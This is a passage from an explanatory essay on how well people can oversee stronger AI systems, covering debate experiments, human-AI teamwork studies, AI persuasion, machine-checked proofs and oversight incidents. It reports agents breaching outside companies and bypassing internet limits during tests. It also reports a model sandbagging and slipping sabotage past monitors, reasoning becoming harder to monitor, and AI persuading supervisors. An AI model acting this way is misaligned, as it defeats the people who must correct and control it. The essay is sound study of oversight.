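Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates by extending the fitted lines, assuming that the lines do not plateau. They could not observe the rates directly because the models' ratings ranged only from 1103 to 1377, which put no pair more than 274 points apart.

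### From 274 points to a superintelligence

A gap of 274 Elo points is small, since the Elo formula implies that the weaker model would still win about 17% of the time. A top chess program might be 1,100 points above an International Master. If a superintelligence were that far above its overseers in general ability, the estimate would depend almost entirely on whether the linear trends continued.

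In Debate and Wargames, better models became better overseers without becoming much better at evading oversight. If that continued, progress in AI would favour the overseers, provided that they had trustworthy models to help them. Recchia and colleagues doubt this reading of the debate result. The questions stayed equally hard, so the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers. Researchers would have to make the questions harder as the judges improved to find out whether the judges had become better at weighing arguments. Recchia and colleagues also cite evidence that language models often fail to find the error in a subtly incorrect program, even for problems that they can solve themselves. Overseers may therefore gain less than it seems from having to check work rather than produce it.

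When the systems in these experiments misled their judges, it was mostly because researchers had told them to. Their behavior may not show how a system that wants to deceive people, and has had practice, would act. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, often refused to play the wargame. The tests can also make oversight look harder than it is, since a system assigned to defend a falsehood half the time is harder to judge than a mostly honest one. For this reason, Elasky and colleagues let their models argue for what they believed.

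Engels and colleagues hope that more realistic games will eventually yield an estimate of the chance that people lose control of a superintelligence. They note that experts disagree widely. LeCun thinks the chance is negligible, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put it at 10–20%, and Turing and Hinton considered loss of control the default outcome. More realistic games would narrow the disagreement only if results at small capability gaps predicted results at large ones, and the chess handicaps showed how badly people can misjudge that before playing the games.

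Researchers can widen the gap between judge and AI by using much weaker judges, but they still need questions whose answers someone has already worked out. Forecasting questions partly avoid this limit. A judge could hear two AIs debate whether inflation will fall next year, give a verdict, and later learn whether it was right, even if no human expert could have told her at the time. But each test would take a year, and a system that planned to mislead people only once, when it mattered, could argue honestly in all of them.

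## What happens when people supervise AI systems in practice

Doctors, analysts and others who work with AI often see the system's suggestion before making the decision themselves. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, nearly all of which used this arrangement. The experiments came out between January 2020 and June 2023, so few involved systems like ChatGPT.

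To combine results in different units, they used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores. A positive value means that the person and the AI together did better than the party they were compared with.

| Person and AI together, compared with | Average g |
|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
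| The person, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The AI, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

AI therefore helped people on average, but where the AI was better than people, involving them made the results worse. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence level made no significant difference.

Two of the experiments show how this happens. Both used the same screen layout and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. In 1,000 reviews, the AI alone would get 730 right and the pair 690, so people must have changed 40 more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they corrected 170 more answers per 1,000 than they made wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task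 are also worse at telling when to trust the AI, much as in the calculation about flagged chess moves.

These experiments give good reason to doubt that a person can improve a stronger system's average score by making the final decision. They are a weaker reason to remove the person, since a supervisor who lowers accuracy by four points could still be worth having if she stops the one decision in 1,000 that would kill a patient. The experiments also provide little evidence about a system that is trying to evade her oversight.

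### Newer systems and fading skills

The pattern has continued since the arrival of generative AI, which writes text or makes images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and found that people with AI again did better than people alone (g = +0.53). In the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, the pair again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job, although those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

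The review is itself an example of people supervising AI. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each of three stages. If the agents had misread 5% of the papers, a random sample of 30 would include none of them about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). A second agent, using a model from a different company or model family, checked more of the work, but the researchers acknowledge that different models can make similar mistakes.

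The same gap appears in medicine. In a 2024 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Supervisors may also lose the skill they need to check the system. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics introduced the AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

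### Talking the supervisor round

A system that explains its recommendations could also talk its supervisor into accepting bad ones. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (first released in June 2026 and later revised), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute measured how persuasive current systems are. They asked people to rate a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with either an AI or a human persuader, which typically took 14 minutes.

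The strongest human group was 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Many of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, but they still moved opinions 4.1 points less than the AI did.

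The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell which partners had made more false claims.

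In a separate test with real money, an AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned AI could use persuasion on the people auditing it, but they did not test auditors. Their participants were online volunteers with no duty to be sceptical and no records to check. The persuasive effect also faded, from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. This fading would matter a lot in an election campaign, but it wouldn't help a supervisor who had already approved an irreversible action.

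An employer could copy the researchers' remedy and make the system write briefly and slowly, as Google DeepMind did when it limited its AI critic to 150 words. This is harder when one person has to approve hundreds of actions a day. That person would be safer with evidence they could check without following an argument.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematicians sometimes have such evidence. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all written by an unreleased model. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. As with proof-carrying code, a fairly small program checks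 every step of a Lean proof, so people don't have to trust the AI that wrote it.

One of the papers is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. It argues over 199 pages that no zero has a real part above 7/8, a big step towards the Riemann hypothesis. The formal statement of the result takes nine lines and uses the standard definition of the function. An expert can read those nine lines to confirm that they state the result correctly, and rely on Lean to check the proof.

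This kind of checking became more important with the October release, which contained hundreds of results. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented attempts at ten research problems and warned that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, said that staff had helped formalise the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the October results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

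OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues counted 14 more that had needed repairs by 10 October. The three withdrawals don't give an error rate, because few people could have read more than a handful of the papers in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to have errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is mainly worried about the proofs that haven't been verified in Lean. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

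Even a correct Lean proof can mislead people if it proves something other than what they think. Suppose a paper claims that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the theorem stated in Lean covers only even numbers below a billion. Lean would rightly accept the proof, but the paper's claim would still be unproved.

A milder version of this happened with OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found that the Lean code often used stronger conditions than the corresponding steps in the written paper, so the code did not guarantee that the paper was correct. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the study, thinks the code contains a different solution from the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan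 Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements for the October results matched the original problems.

Later in October OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underpins much of particle physics, but did not publish it. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before it is published. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's Claude model. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report, says that researchers verified it within about a week, but does not explain how. It also quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim on OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. He said the result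 had simplified his own work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof.

As with interactive proofs, mathematicians can accept such results without trusting the system only because they can state exactly what they want proved. Nobody can define a safe plan for running an electricity grid in nine lines of Lean.

### Agents that exceeded their permission

AI agents that act on real computers can do harm before anyone has checked their work. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. The attack ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI reports in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that it found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later concluded that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents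 had taken part, although the test was supposed to keep them isolated from one another.

Other cases took longer to come to light. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). These are only the incidents somebody noticed, so we can't tell from them what share of such behaviour supervisors catch.

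In August OpenAI required its strictest security for all work with its new Astra models and kept many training and testing jobs on hold until they met the new standard. In September an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other work that let its most capable models use tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

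In these cases people were slow to see what the agents were doing, but could still stop them once they knew. The pauses are also evidence against the view that competition will always push a company to carry on. But none of these agents was a superintelligence, and they ran on computers the developers controlled.

The incidents are also limited evidence of how AI systems behave in ordinary use. The July attack took place in a test of hacking ability, and human errors in setting up tests contributed to Anthropic's cases. Still, a company that can't reliably keep an agent inside a test has reason to be cautious about giving it wider access.

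### Reasoning that is harder to read

People can notice trouble sooner by reading a model's *chain of thought*, the text it produces while working through a problem. OpenAI expanded this kind of monitoring in August. On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, whose documentation reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use the model's chain of thought, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

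According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, over what appears in its chain of thought, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When told to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that it hid secret messages in innocent-looking text. OpenAI also stressed that most of the worrying results came from tests in which Astra had been told to hide what it was doing.

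The same document describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. Fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour or poorer detection. Suppose Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitors flag 80 of those cases. If Astra gets 40 flags, it may have misbehaved 50 times and been caught at the same 80% rate, or misbehaved 100 times and been caught 40% of the time.

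OpenAI's monitors also look at what a model does, so they could notice a deleted file even if the model never wrote about deleting it. This makes the more worrying interpretation less likely but doesn't rule it out. OpenAI could test it by planting known cases of misbehaviour among the tasks and counting how many the monitors catch. The company concluded that it needs ways to audit models that don't depend on their chain of thought.

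Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers of the network repeatedly. This can let a model do more of its work in numbers that people can't read before it produces any text. The safety experts Fortune interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further. Kokotajlo, who once worked on governance at OpenAI, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping models' reasoning readable, because others might go further even if OpenAI did not.
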